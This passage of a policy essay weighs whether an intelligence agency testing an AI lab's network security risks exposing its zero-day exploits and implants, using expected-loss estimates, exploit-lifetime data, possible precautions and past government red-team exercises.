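The agency could avoid most of this by asking the lab not to share anything it finds during the test. The 2015 law would allow this, because sharing under it is voluntary. But the request would contradict what the government and the industry otherwise ask of labs. Gekker and colleagues found that experts ranked sharing threat information and incident reports as the second most important priority for AI security. An open letter attributed to OpenAI, Anthropic and others also called on technology companies to share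 threat intelligence with one another, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*.

The government often depends on companies to tell it about attacks. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives the example of an AI-driven attack that Anthropic discovered through its own monitoring. If Anthropic had not reported the attack, officials might not have known about it.

Asking a lab to keep a discovery quiet is dangerous because the lab may have found a real intruder rather than the test team. Imagine 100 tests at labs with the 30% chance of a hidden intruder used earlier. Suppose the defenders find the test team half the time, and their search also uncovers one in ten of the hidden intruders. They would find the test team 50 times and a foreign intelligence service 3 times. These numbers are invented, but they show that a blanket order to stay silent would occasionally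 suppress the warnings other labs most need. The defenders could not tell which discoveries these were, because both kinds would look like the work of a capable state.

Advance notice to a few trusted people makes a blanket order unnecessary. The agency might brief a security manager at the lab, one person at CISA and one at the lab's security vendor. When analysts prepare a warning, the trusted person checks whether the indicators belong to the test, holds the warning if they do, and releases it immediately if they don't. The person at the vendor could also stop a signature that the lab's staff had prompted without telling their manager.

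The agency can run this check in two ways. It can give the trusted people a list of its indicators beforehand, so they can answer within minutes, even at night. But anyone who stole the list could search for the tools without waiting for the test. Or the agency can keep the list to itself and have the trusted people send it each question. This gives away less in advance, but any response to a real warning has to wait for the agency's answer, and the agency must keep somebody on duty throughout the test.

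Either method tells more people that a test is happening and roughly when. Holding back a warning without explanation would also hint to the analysts that a test is under way. The agency could reduce this risk by asking for a delay of a few days while it retires the exposed servers and rebuilds the files. The analysts could then publish the indicators for the old servers and files without harm. A delay would do much less to protect the tools' code and behaviour, which the agency cannot replace in a week.

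The check could also fail if the trusted person asked only whose tool the analysts had found. A rival that had captured the agency's implant could use it inside the same lab, much as Turla used Iranian implants against new victims. The trusted person would recognise the implant and hold back a warning about a real attack. To prevent this, the trusted person also has to ask whether the agency carried out the particular action. The agency can answer only if its operators keep detailed records, which attackers would also have reason to steal.

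Advance notice doesn't settle what to do about the zero-day. Once the lab's analysts understand the flaw, holding back the report leaves other companies exposed to anyone else who knows about it. The Jian case shows that this danger is real. Lockheed Martin's report of an attack deprived the Americans of an exploit, but it also led Microsoft to fix a flaw that APT31 was using. If someone had persuaded Lockheed Martin to stay silent to protect the exploit, APT31 could have gone on using the flaw against American targets.

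## How large the expected loss is

Judging the fifth premise requires considering both the chance of exposure and the size of the loss. The loss depends on which parts of the tool get out and what others do with them.

### Four kinds of loss

The tool may stop working if the software's maker fixes the flaw or security companies update their products to detect the implant. The fix can come quickly. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) reports that zero-days stay unfixed for a median of nine days and a mean of 34 after someone detects an attack.

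A rival may reuse the tool, as Buckeye did. The victims may be allied ministries or American companies, so the agency doesn't bear all of this loss. The reuse can last for years if nobody reports the flaw, and even if the lab reports it, the rival still has some time because many organisations install fixes slowly. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 days to 43. But in the data that *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) examines, attackers had exploited the median flaw of 2025 by the day it became public, though the data do not prove that AI is why attackers have sped up.

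Investigators may also be able to uncover the agency's past and current operations from as little as a fingerprint of the tool or a server address. The loss depends on how widely the agency has used the tool. A program written only for the test would expose no other operations, but if the agency is running the same implant in twenty foreign ministries, it could lose access to all twenty.

Finally, the agency's methods may become recognisable, and replacing every program would not hide them. This loss probably lasts longest, and the agency may never find out about it.

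| Loss | What a rival or defender needs | Do cheaper replacement flaws reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool stops working | The flaw, or a stable part of the implant's code | Yes for an exploit, little for an implant |
| A rival reuses it | A working copy or a detailed recording | Little, because the victims suffer regardless of what the exploit cost |
| Operations come to light | A fingerprint, an address or similar code | No |
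| Methods become recognisable | Records of what the operators did | No |

### How long zero-days lasted before AI

When an exploit is exposed, the agency loses the years it could have kept using it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, has the best public data on how long exploits stay usable. The data came from a private research group, called BUSBY in the study. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The data leave out another 20 to 30 operationally sensitive exploits, which may be the ones most like an agency's best.

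The average exploit lasted 6.9 years after its discovery. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile. A steady loss at that rate would imply an average life of about 17 years, well above 6.9. Ablon and Bogart report the median across one-year periods, which probably understates the effect of years when many flaws became public at once. The average lifetime is therefore the safer figure for estimating what an agency would lose.

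Even in 2017, not everyone accepted RAND's estimate of how long exploits last. At Exodus, a company that had supplied an exploit to a law enforcement customer, the average seemed closer to one year and the maximum three, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. RAND's own data give some support for a shorter lifespan, since exploits that BUSBY had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that the sample was small and possibly unusual, and that the study measured how often flaws became public. The study could not count discoveries of the same flaw by rival services, which would have kept quiet about them.

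The expected loss depends heavily on this dispute. Exposing an exploit in a test loses the agency about seven times as much use if the exploit would have lasted another seven years rather than one.

### How AI changed those lifetimes in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US firms, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and Cisco, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that under the programme these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to Chinese technology firms, which had no access. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of which they had not yet disclosed.

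Some of those flaws may have been in an agency's stockpile. An AI lab's network probably runs mostly on products from firms like these, so a test would rely on exploits for the products now being searched most heavily for flaws. Exploits for Chinese products, which an agency might want for operations abroad, may stay usable for longer.

There is no sign yet that attackers are running out of zero-days. Mosk counted the flaws in the Glasswing firms' products that attackers were already exploiting when the flaws became public, and found no change. But there were only about four a month, so a moderate fall could easily go unnoticed in six months of data. Attackers had also developed most of these exploits before the programme began, and Mosk expects any effect to come with a lag. The count also cannot measure an agency's private losses, because if Microsoft fixes a flaw without knowing that the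 NSA was using it, the flaw looks like one that nobody had exploited.

A benchmark of AI agents on Windows gives a more direct measure of how long flaws now survive. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models search 12 core parts of a December 2025 version of Windows, without source code or hints about where to look. The models made 248 findings, and 44% of them still crashed a version released nine months later. But of the 64 more serious findings, which might let an attacker run code remotely or gain greater control of a machine, only ten (16%) still worked. At RAND's average lifetime, roughly 90% of a stockpile would survive nine months.

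That comparison overstates the change for an agency's best exploits, which may rely on flaws that current models do not find. Different searchers also still find different flaws. Only 16 of the 70 distinct defects that survived appeared in more than one model's results, and the models' findings matched only 58 of the 228 vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed over the nine months. Others may therefore take a while to find a flaw that one model finds cheaply.

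It is less clear whether defenders will eventually find every flaw. *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a limit in which they do and attackers have no zero-days left, but it also raises the serious possibility that each new generation of models will find more elaborate flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) points out that new code keeps adding flaws, which is a reason to doubt that the supply will run out.

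A simplified version of its model shows how this affects an exploit's lifetime. Suppose that new code adds *a* flaws a year and that searchers find each hidden flaw at a rate of *r* a year. The number of hidden flaws settles at *a/r*, and each one lasts 1/*r* years on average. If AI doubles *r*, both figures halve. RAND's 6.9 years would become about three and a half, but some hidden flaws would always remain. In the Windows benchmark, the strongest model, GPT-6 Sol, was far from running out of bugs to find. It found 43 new ones in the last third of its budget, nearly twice as many as in the middle third.

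### What the Mythos test involved

The most publicised evidence that an agency could quickly find new ways to break in is a test of Mythos on classified US government systems. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that social media users then repeated the remark without its context.

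An unnamed US official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together and that it had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official added that the model had not necessarily exploited them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) describes the exercise as agencies testing their own defences and notes that nobody claims an outsider got in.

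So this was not a test of an AI lab's network. It is also unclear what kind of flaws Mythos found. The agency would get a replacement exploit to use elsewhere from a zero-day in widely used software, but not from a bad setting on one government server.

Other reports suggest that the NSA has the means to replace hacking tools it loses. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using Mythos, though it was unclear how. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Engineers Deploy Inside NSA to Run Mythos Cyber AI*, citing the *Financial Times*, says about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, possibly to support offensive operations against countries such as China and Iran.

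### What is cheap to replace and what is not

Flaws are now cheap to find. In the Windows benchmark, each distinct bug cost $11 to $386 on average, depending on the model. But a bug that crashes a computer still has to be turned into an exploit, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that building a sophisticated exploit can take a lot of labour.

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that the price of a complete attack need not fall to the cost of running a model. In 2024 one exploit buyer publicly offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days. Such buyers pay for exploits that are reliable, hard to detect and exclusive, and a list of possible bugs is none of these. Two of the three authors work for a security company, Bynario, but their argument is consistent with older evidence. BUSBY took a median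 of only 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and Ablon and Bogart concluded that even then labour was not the main part of the price.

AI therefore probably reduces the loss when an exploit stops working, because the exploit would have stopped working sooner anyway and the agency can find a substitute faster. This reduction could shrink if defenders removed so many flaws that useful ones became scarce.

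Implants are different because, even if AI helps programmers rewrite one, the agency would still have to replace the old one on every machine where it runs, without alerting the owners. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could solve a set of hacking challenges in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. This is weak evidence of how hard it would be to replace implants, because no defenders were looking for the agents, and an implant is valuable because it stays hidden from people who are looking.

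AI may even increase the loss from reuse. Rebuilding the Equation Group's exploit took rare expertise, but models that can find flaws in Windows without its source code could also help a rival's engineers understand a captured program. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on the progress another had left on a target system. A less capable service than Buckeye might now get something useful from a recording.

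### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a lab has a 30% chance of hosting hidden access, an intruder there has a 40% chance of a view of the tested systems, and an intruder with that view has a 25% chance of capturing something that seriously damages the tool. The 40% is a little higher than the one in three used earlier, because this test runs all the way from the internet to the model weights. The intruder route then has a probability of

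0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 3%.

Suppose also that serious exposure through vendors and sharing has a 3% chance, and exposure through an insider 1%. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them exposes the tool is

1 − (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.99) = 6.9%.

Using the same tool at five labs raises the total chance of exposure to about 30%, again assuming independence. If a clean search lowers the chance of hidden access to 18%, the total for a single test falls only to about 5.7%, because the search doesn't affect the other two routes.

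The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Total with a lower value | Total with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden access | 30% | 4.9% if 10% | 13.1% if 95% |
| View of the tested systems | 40% | 4.7% if 10% | 9.7% if 80% |
| Useful capture | 25% | 4.5% if 5% | 12.6% if 75% |
| Vendor and sharing route | 3% | 4.9% if 1% | 28.0% if 25% |
| Insider route | 1% | 6.1% if 0.2% | 10.6% if 5% |

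The vendor and sharing route has the widest range, from 3% to 25%. If the lab's defenders find the test team half the time, as supposed earlier, 3% means that only about one discovery in 17 does serious damage. That might be reasonable if someone at the lab can hold back a warning. Otherwise, half of the discoveries might damage the tool, which gives the 25%. The lab's own defenders could then be a bigger danger to the tool than a foreign spy, even if the spy is almost certainly there.

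Within a single test, the total chance of exposure would be 7% if the three kinds of exposure never happened together and 3% if they overlapped as much as possible. Overlap matters more across five labs, where the chance ranges from 6.9% to about 34% depending on how closely the labs' results are linked. Labs that use the same security vendor are likely to get the same result, since software that misses the implant at one lab will probably miss it at the next. This makes 30% too high an estimate of the chance of any exposure, but it also means that one new detection signature could reveal the tool at all five labs. One route can also help another. For example, an informer who tells a rival when to record might raise the chance of useful capture from 25% to 75%.

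### Comparing the loss with what the test teaches

Suppose the tool is worth $100 million, with $6 million of that in the exploit and $94 million in the implant, the operations that rely on it and the operators' methods. If any exposure destroys all of this value, these chances give an expected loss of about $6.9 million per test, of which the exploit accounts for only $0.4 million. This overstates the loss when a rival gets only a server address, but it also leaves out the harm to anyone the rival attacks with the tool.

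The benefit to weigh against this loss comes mainly when ordinary tools fail. Suppose that in those cases the best tool has a 50% chance of revealing a weakness that the lab then repairs, and that the repair lowers the chance of a $10 billion theft by five percentage points. The expected benefit of using the best tool is then $250 million multiplied by the chance that ordinary tools fail.

At a lab where ordinary tools fail 2% of the time, the gain from using the agency's best tool is $5 million, less than the expected loss, so the agency should hold it back. If ordinary tools fail half the time, the gain is $125 million and the agency should use its best tool. The gain equals the expected loss at a failure rate of about 3%, or about 27% if the tool were worth $1 billion.

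The expected loss therefore depends more on the value of the tool and the strength of the lab's security than on the exact chance of a hidden intruder. The reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 suggest that, for now, testers could usually break in with ordinary tools. The case for using better tools will strengthen as the labs improve their security.

The example treats the tool as a single package, but the lab would learn more from some parts than from others. It would learn fairly little from a zero-day, because Anthropic already concedes that no developer can stop a state that uses new ones. It is harder to learn whether the lab would notice a skilled intruder once inside, and this depends on the implant and the operators' methods. Losing those parts would also harm the agency most.

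### Why not search for the intruder instead?

The strongest objection to holding tools back because of hidden access is that a rival's presence in the lab makes a search more valuable as well as making the test more dangerous. If a rival is already inside, finding it matters more than testing whether the lab can be broken into again, so an agency that takes the danger seriously should be looking for the intruder.

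The numbers support the objection. With a 30% chance of hidden access, a search that finds half of all intruders has a 15% chance of finding one. If removing the intruder is worth $500 million, the search is worth $75 million on average. A clean result also lowers the chance that a later test exposes the $100 million tool, but only by about one percentage point, which is worth roughly $1 million. The agency should therefore search mainly because it may catch a spy, not to protect its tools.

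The objection doesn't show that the agency should use its best tools in that case. A known intruder has already proved that the lab is vulnerable, so the agency would learn less from another break-in until the lab has removed the intruder and repaired the damage. Hidden access therefore increases the expected loss from an immediate test and makes the test less useful.

A search also cannot replace testing altogether, because it only looks for intruders who are there now. A test shows how the next one might get in and whether anyone would notice, which even a lab with no intruder needs to know. The objection is therefore mainly about whether the search should come first, and it counts most heavily against an agency that cites the risk of foreign spies as its reason for not testing but makes no effort to find them.

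## Precautions that reduce exposure, and what each costs in realism

An agency can reduce the risk to its hacking tools by making it less likely that a rival is watching the test, or by using fewer valuable tools. Most of these precautions also make the test less like a real attack, so the lab learns less from it.

### Searching the lab before the test

A compromise assessment makes it less likely that a foreign intruder watches the test. In the earlier example, a clean result lowered the chance of hidden access from 30% to 18%. The assessment doesn't reduce the risk of exposure through the lab's security vendor, shared warnings or an informer.

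The US military already runs such searches for other governments. In a "hunt forward" mission, a team from Cyber Command, which handles the military's hacking and network defence, visits a partner country by invitation and looks for intruders on its networks. The team works beside the host's staff on a strictly defensive task, according to Cyber Command's *Cyber 101*. A 2021 mission with CISA, in response to the SolarWinds supply-chain attack, found eight files linked to Russian intelligence.

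Such a team might find more at an AI lab than a commercial firm would, because it may know a rival's tools from secret intelligence, and the lab's engineers would know which activity on their network is normal. But there may not be enough hunters. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, the command's head, Rudd (2026), told senators that his force had carried out more than two dozen hunts in 2025 but was too small for the threats it faced. The hunts are also for foreign governments, not American companies. Rudd does mention research agreements with industry that let his experts help network defenders get better at detecting intruders, and such an agreement could be a starting point for a hunt at a lab.

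The lab would have to let government staff look through its systems. GovCIO Media's *Cyber Command Finishes its First ‘Hunt Forward’ Operation in Latin America* quotes Brigadier General Reid Novotny as saying that the whole point of these missions is to learn something on a partner's network and bring it back. A lab might hesitate because hunters could see unreleased work, and because Rudd also runs the NSA, which scrutinises the lab's models.

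A search also puts the lab's defenders on guard. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs simulated attacks on banks and other financial firms, warns that security staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual. Staff who have just spent weeks searching for intruders would be too. The agency could wait for them to relax, but a clean search result becomes less reliable over time. At the invented rate of one break-in every three years, the chance of a new intruder during a three-month wait is 8%, which would raise the 18% to about 25%.

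### Checking each machine before using a tool

The NSA has used a quicker check on individual machines. The Shadow Brokers' leak included scripts by an NSA team called Territorial Dispute, which searched a hacked computer for signs of other states' hackers. According to The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers* (2018), Boldizsár Bencsáth and colleagues at CrySyS Lab in Hungary studied the scripts and found that in 2013 the agency was tracking at least 45 state hacking operations, most of them by only two to five traces each.

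The scripts also told operators to pull back if they found one particular file ("UNKNOWN – PLEASE PULL BACK") and to seek help if they found certain others. An intelligence official told The Intercept that the agency had grown concerned about other hackers on the same machine who "could steal or figure out what we were doing". The code is good evidence that operators looked for rivals before exposing more of their tools, but the explanation comes from anonymous officials, and the practice may have changed since 2013.

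An operator has to use the exploit to break into a machine before running the check, so the check can protect only later tools, such as the implant. In an authorised test, the lab could let the team log in and run the check before the attack. But the check covers one machine at a time, so it would miss an intruder on a network device or in the central log store.

A scan for known traces also finds only hackers whose traces the agency already knows. The NSA's list may be ahead of commercial ones, since the agency appears to have tracked some tools of the hacking group Dark Hotel about three years before outside researchers discovered them. That makes the list worth stealing, because a rival who obtained it would learn which of its own tools the NSA could recognise.

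A team that finds a rival while testing a lab would have to withdraw and tell the company what it had found, whereas an operator on a foreign target can simply withdraw. The test would then end early, without showing how much further the team could have gone.

### Starting the test from inside

The agency can avoid using its zero-day exploit by asking the lab to give the team access. Suppose the exploit would have given the team control of the server that employees use to connect from home. Instead, a manager who knows about the test gives the team an administrator's login for that server, and the test starts there.

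Gekker and colleagues recommend assumptions of this kind for tests at the OC5 level. The team would get an insider's passwords, network access that simulates the use of a zero-day, entry to the company's buildings and detailed knowledge of its systems. These advantages would reflect intelligence about what the most capable states can do.

The rest of the attack is real, so the test can still show whether the defenders notice somebody moving through the network, whether they can contain the team, and how close the team gets to the model weights. It cannot show whether the exploit would have worked or whether anyone would have noticed it. The defenders may also lose their first chance to catch the attack, because an exploit may make a program crash or restart, while an administrator's login can look like ordinary work.

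The lab can already assume that a new zero-day would work, so the bigger loss is not learning whether the defenders would have noticed the entry. This matters because early detection might be the best protection against an exploit that nobody can block.

European financial regulators use a more limited form of this method. Their testers have less time than real attackers and must obey the law, so the regulation lets the company give a stuck team some help, called a "leg-up". The security firm mnemonic's *Leg-ups in TIBER testing* advises giving the smallest leg-up that keeps the test moving. A test that starts inside needs the same caution, because if the lab gives the team more access than the exploit would have given, a successful attack shows less about the lab's defences.

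Banerjee and Aarne suggest that tests of attacks on models start by giving the attackers every advantage, including full access and knowledge of the defences, and then remove some of these in each later round. The results would show how strong the defences must be to stop each kind of attacker. An agency could test a network in the same way without using a zero-day in any round. Gekker and colleagues suggest that near-continuous testing may be more valuable than occasional exercises, and an agency could repeat this kind of test often without the added risk of exposure that comes with each repeated use of a real exploit.

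If the agency asks for control of one brand of server, people who see the request may guess that it has an exploit for that product. Asking for several kinds of access, including some for which it has no exploit, would make the guess less reliable.

Simulated access doesn't protect the implant or the operators' methods. In the earlier example, the exploit accounted for $6 million of the tool's $100 million value, so leaving it out would reduce the expected loss only from $6.9 million to about $6.5 million.

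### Tools built for one test

To protect the implant, the agency could write a new one for the test and never use it elsewhere. An intruder, a vendor or an employee might still get a copy, but it would reveal little about operations abroad. In the example, the new implant would be worth making even if it cost a few million dollars, provided that the agency's operators also avoided their usual methods.

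The new implant would need its own control servers and entirely new code, because shared code can reveal a tool's origin, as it did with Jian. Writing everything from scratch takes longer and may produce a worse tool.

Using a weaker tool makes some results hard to interpret. If the lab misses a hastily written implant, it would probably miss a better one, but if it catches the implant, testers still don't know whether it would catch those that Chinese or Russian services use. Testers can still learn a great deal from weaker tools where defences are poor. In the 1997 exercise that Banerjee and Aarne cite, an NSA team using public tools found weaknesses across government and critical infrastructure, and the findings led to the creation of what became Cyber Command.

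A disposable implant also lets the lab learn more after the test. The European Central Bank runs TIBER-EU, a framework for testing financial firms. Its *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) suggests that defenders search all their logs for steps by the testers that the logs recorded but the defenders did not detect. The defenders may then list the detection rules they have added. An agency that used its regular implant would have to forbid this exercise or let the lab write rules for detecting a tool the agency still needed.

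The agency would also lose little if the test exposed a retired exploit, meaning one for a flaw that the software's maker has already fixed. But such an exploit would work only if the lab had not installed the fix or had removed it for the test.

### Keeping telemetry inside the lab

The lab could keep all telemetry on its own servers, if its detection software allows this. That would stop automatic uploads, but staff could still email the vendor, and an intruder might still be able to read the lab's logs.

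Switching off the vendor's cloud service removes a defence that a real attacker would have to get past. If the test team succeeds while the service is off, the lab can't tell whether the service would have stopped them. Real attackers would also face weaker defences throughout the test, which could last months. The European Commission's regulation calls for at least 12 weeks of active attack.

The lab could restrict uploads from only the machines that the team plans to attack, but the team may not know in advance which machines those will be. Changing the settings could also reveal the test to the administrators who make the change, or to an intruder watching for changes.

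A milder option is to block file samples but let the software keep sending descriptions of what it detects. The vendor's cloud could still recognise some attacks. It would also receive file fingerprints and server addresses, but these would do little harm if the agency had created the files and rented the servers only for this test.

### A small informed group

Telling few people about the test reduces the risk from insiders and makes the test more realistic. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) says the informed group should be as small as possible. The group has a leader, a stand-in for the leader, technical experts and usually a senior executive who can settle problems. It can also include a trusted contact at an outside company whose systems are part of the test. Lawyers and purchasing staff who help for a short time learn only the outline.

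A lab could include a contact at its security vendor in the same way. The European rules already cover the possibility that an outside provider's staff detect a test. In that case, Article 11 of the regulation (reproduced in Springlex, 2025) requires the informed group to propose ways to continue the test while keeping it secret.

Even a small group has to keep the secret for a long time. The ECB's timetable allows 24 weeks for preparation, four to six for gathering intelligence on likely attackers, and 14 or 15 for the attack. Anyone who joined at the start would have to stay silent for about ten months, which would give an informer plenty of time to alert a rival.

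The defenders outside the group will probably treat the test as a real attack. If they file a police report, for example, the ECB expects the group's leader to step in, pause the test and reveal as little as possible. But *Purple teaming testing phase*, an older version of the European guidance, provides for cases in which the group cannot stop the response and the defenders have already involved the police, intelligence services or industry bodies. By then, the defenders may have shared the agency's indicators outside the lab. Blocking every warning would also be dangerous, since one might concern a real intruder.

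Telling the defenders about the test would prevent most such warnings, but the test would no longer show how well they detect intrusions. For this reason, European authorities may refuse to certify a test if the company improperly reveals it to the defenders.

### Testing only part of the network

The agency could confine the test to one part of the lab's network, such as a training cluster with no connection to employees' computers. Fewer intruders could watch the test, and fewer employees would notice anything odd. If the cluster had no connection to the security vendor either, automatic uploads would stop. But an intruder who had already reached the cluster, the kind the lab has most reason to fear, could still see the test.

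According to the European Commission's regulation, testing a single system in isolation does not assess a targeted attack on a whole organisation, including its people and processes. A test confined to the cluster could show whether someone inside it could copy the model weights, but not whether an attacker could reach the cluster from an engineer's laptop. Testing a replica on clean equipment would hide the tools even from an intruder in the real cluster, but Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that their own use of replicas "trades some realism for safety".

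### Reporting the flaw after the test

If the team uses a zero-day, the agency can report the flaw to the software's maker when the test ends. Any copy a rival had captured would then stop working against organisations that installed the fix. Reporting does not protect the implant, and it might expose past operations, because investigators who knew about the flaw could search old records for attacks that used it.

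Reporting the flaw mainly protects people outside the agency. In the example, it replaces a 6.9% chance of losing a $6 million exploit with the certainty of losing it. An agency that counted only its own losses would therefore report the flaw only if it saw signs of a capture, and a rival who had quietly recorded the traffic might leave none. The case for reporting every time is stronger if the agency also considers the companies and allied governments that a rival could attack.

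Requiring the agency to report every flaw it used would not make the test less realistic, because the report comes afterwards. But the agency would then probably bring exploits that it expected to lose soon anyway, and it may have more of these as AI shortens the lives of many exploits.

### Combining the precautions

The table compares how far each precaution protects the tools against the four routes.

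| Precaution | Intruder | Vendor | Sharing | Insider | What the test can no longer show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search beforehand | Lowers the chance | No effect | No effect | Little effect | How staff respond when they are not already on alert |
| Check each machine | Protects later tools from known groups | No effect | No effect | No effect | How far the team could have gone, if it turns back |
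| Simulated access | Protects the exploit | Protects the exploit | Protects the exploit | Protects the exploit, unless the access request reveals it | Whether entry would succeed or be noticed |
| Single-use tools | Less to lose | Less to lose | Less to lose | Less to lose | Whether the lab would catch better tools, if it catches these |
| Local-only telemetry | No effect | Stops automatic uploads | Stops signatures based on uploads | No effect | Whether the vendor's cloud would catch the attack |
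| Small informed group | Fewer messages to read | Helps if it includes a vendor contact | Helps if it can hold back warnings | Lowers the chance | Nothing |
| Isolated part of the network | Fewer can watch | Stops uploads if there is no connection | Fewer staff to raise an alarm | Fewer witnesses | Whether an attacker could reach that part |
| Reporting the flaw | Limits reuse of the exploit | Limits reuse of the exploit | Limits reuse of the exploit | Limits reuse of the exploit | Nothing, but the agency may bring lesser exploits |

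Several precautions together can substantially lower the chance of serious exposure, which was 6.9% in the earlier example. Suppose that a clean search reduces the chance of hidden access to 18%, and that confining the test halves the chance of a useful view to 20%. The intruder route falls from 3% to 0.18 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.9%. If local telemetry and a vendor contact reduce the vendor and sharing route to 1%, and a smaller group reduces the insider route to 0.5%, the total is

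1 − (0.991 × 0.99 × 0.995) = 2.4%.

The real figure is probably higher, because the precautions can fail together. The same security manager might arrange the search, change the telemetry settings and decide which warnings to hold back. If that manager worked for a rival, all three would fail. An intruder who evades a good search is also likely to be unusually skilled. If such an intruder captured something useful three times in four instead of once, the total would rise to 4.2%.

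Some precautions also reduce one risk of exposure while increasing another. Keeping the defenders uninformed makes it harder for an informer to learn about the test, but it makes the defenders more likely to warn outsiders. Confining the test to an isolated cluster hides it from most intruders, but an intruder elsewhere in the company may learn from the preparations that a test is coming.

Simulated access and single-use tools can save more money because they reduce what the agency stands to lose. If only $10 million worth of the operators' methods remained at risk, a 2.4% chance of exposure would mean an expected loss of about $240,000, compared with $6.9 million at the start. Most of that saving comes from not using the agency's best tools in the test, so the lab would still not know whether it could detect them.

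## Whether this risk alone explains withheld capabilities

Three claims about hidden intruders are easy to confuse. The first is that a foreign service inside a lab could capture an agency's tools during a test. The second is that this danger would justify the agency withholding its best tools from the test. The third is that agencies do withhold them because of this danger.

The Buckeye and Jian cases show that rivals have obtained American tools and reused them, though nobody has confirmed a capture during an authorised test. Whether the danger justifies withholding tools depends mainly on what they are worth and how often ordinary ones fail, so the answer can vary from lab to lab. Neither point establishes why officials withhold them. An agency could have excellent reasons to fear intruders and still hold back because its lawyers objected, or because no lab had invited it in.

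The claim about motives also assumes that agencies withhold tools when they test AI labs. No public document describes such a test, and the NSA is discreet even about its model testing. Defense One reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part in the voluntary testing programme. The best available evidence comes from government tests of other networks.

### Eligible Receiver 97

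Banerjee and Aarne's precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which an NSA red team used only public tools. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) recounts that the team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to pressure Washington into changing its policies. The team got far enough into the Defense Department's networks to seriously disrupt military command.

Keith Abernethy, who ran the team's targeting, later said that "we only played about 30% of what we could have". The rest might have been secret tools or more attacks with the same public ones. Much of the record is still classified. Abernethy has campaigned for its release and blames "politics and agendas" for the delay.

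Public tools suited the 1997 exercise even without the risk of exposing the NSA's own. A team playing North Korea had little reason to use the agency's best exploits, and its success with tools anyone could download probably alarmed officials more than success with those exploits would have.

Fear of hidden intruders could still have been one reason. In a campaign later named Moonlight Maze, hackers whom investigators traced to Russia had been taking files from US military and research computers since about 1996, so some of the networks in the exercise may already have had an intruder. However, Martelle does not mention that the planners worried about this.

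### The methods that sufficed for CISA

CISA publishes accounts of some of its red-team tests. The most detailed, from July 2024, describes a test of a large federal agency under a programme called SilentShield. CISA can legally look for weaknesses in federal systems without the target agency's permission, and the team gave the defenders no notice.

The team entered one part of the network through a web server with a known flaw, which the agency had left unpatched for three months. It entered another part by phishing, or tricking an employee with a deceptive message. There it found a file of passwords that a former employee had left on a shared drive. Two of the accounts had kept the same passwords for more than eight years, and they gave the team control of the whole Windows network. The team then moved into another organisation's network. After five months the agency's security staff still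 did not seem to be investigating, so CISA told them about the test.

The SilentShield team used more than seven implants, some of them custom-made, to teach the defenders to look for suspicious behaviour instead of particular files. It left the agency's logs intact so that the defenders could trace what it had done, and spent three months helping them improve their detection. A team that had to keep its implants secret could hardly have worked this way.

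In an earlier test, a CISA team went undetected at an organisation with mature security, even when it tried to provoke a response (CISA, 2023). Simple methods did not get the team into every system, though. A login system that asked for a second proof of identity kept it out of one sensitive system, and the team ran out of time before it could break into another.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a security test at an operator of critical infrastructure. The team sent phishing emails to 13 employees, and one ran the malicious files, but a technical control blocked the attack. The team then found a web shell, a small program that gives remote control of a web server, already installed on one of the operator's machines. The operator's defenders had not known about it and believed an earlier security test had probably left it there. The team reported the web shell, used it to get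 in, and took over much of the network, mostly with public tools.

That test resembles the situation at a compromised lab, since the government team found that somebody else had already created a way in, and it continued the test. If the web shell had belonged to a foreign service, the service would have learned something about CISA's methods, but it could already have downloaded most of the tools itself.

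In August 2026 CISA published a comparison of two tests it had run at the same time. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how the team got into a government services organisation through a web application that still had its default passwords. The team used the application to send phishing emails from an internal address, then took over the network using a modified open-source tool and two insecure settings, and nobody responded.

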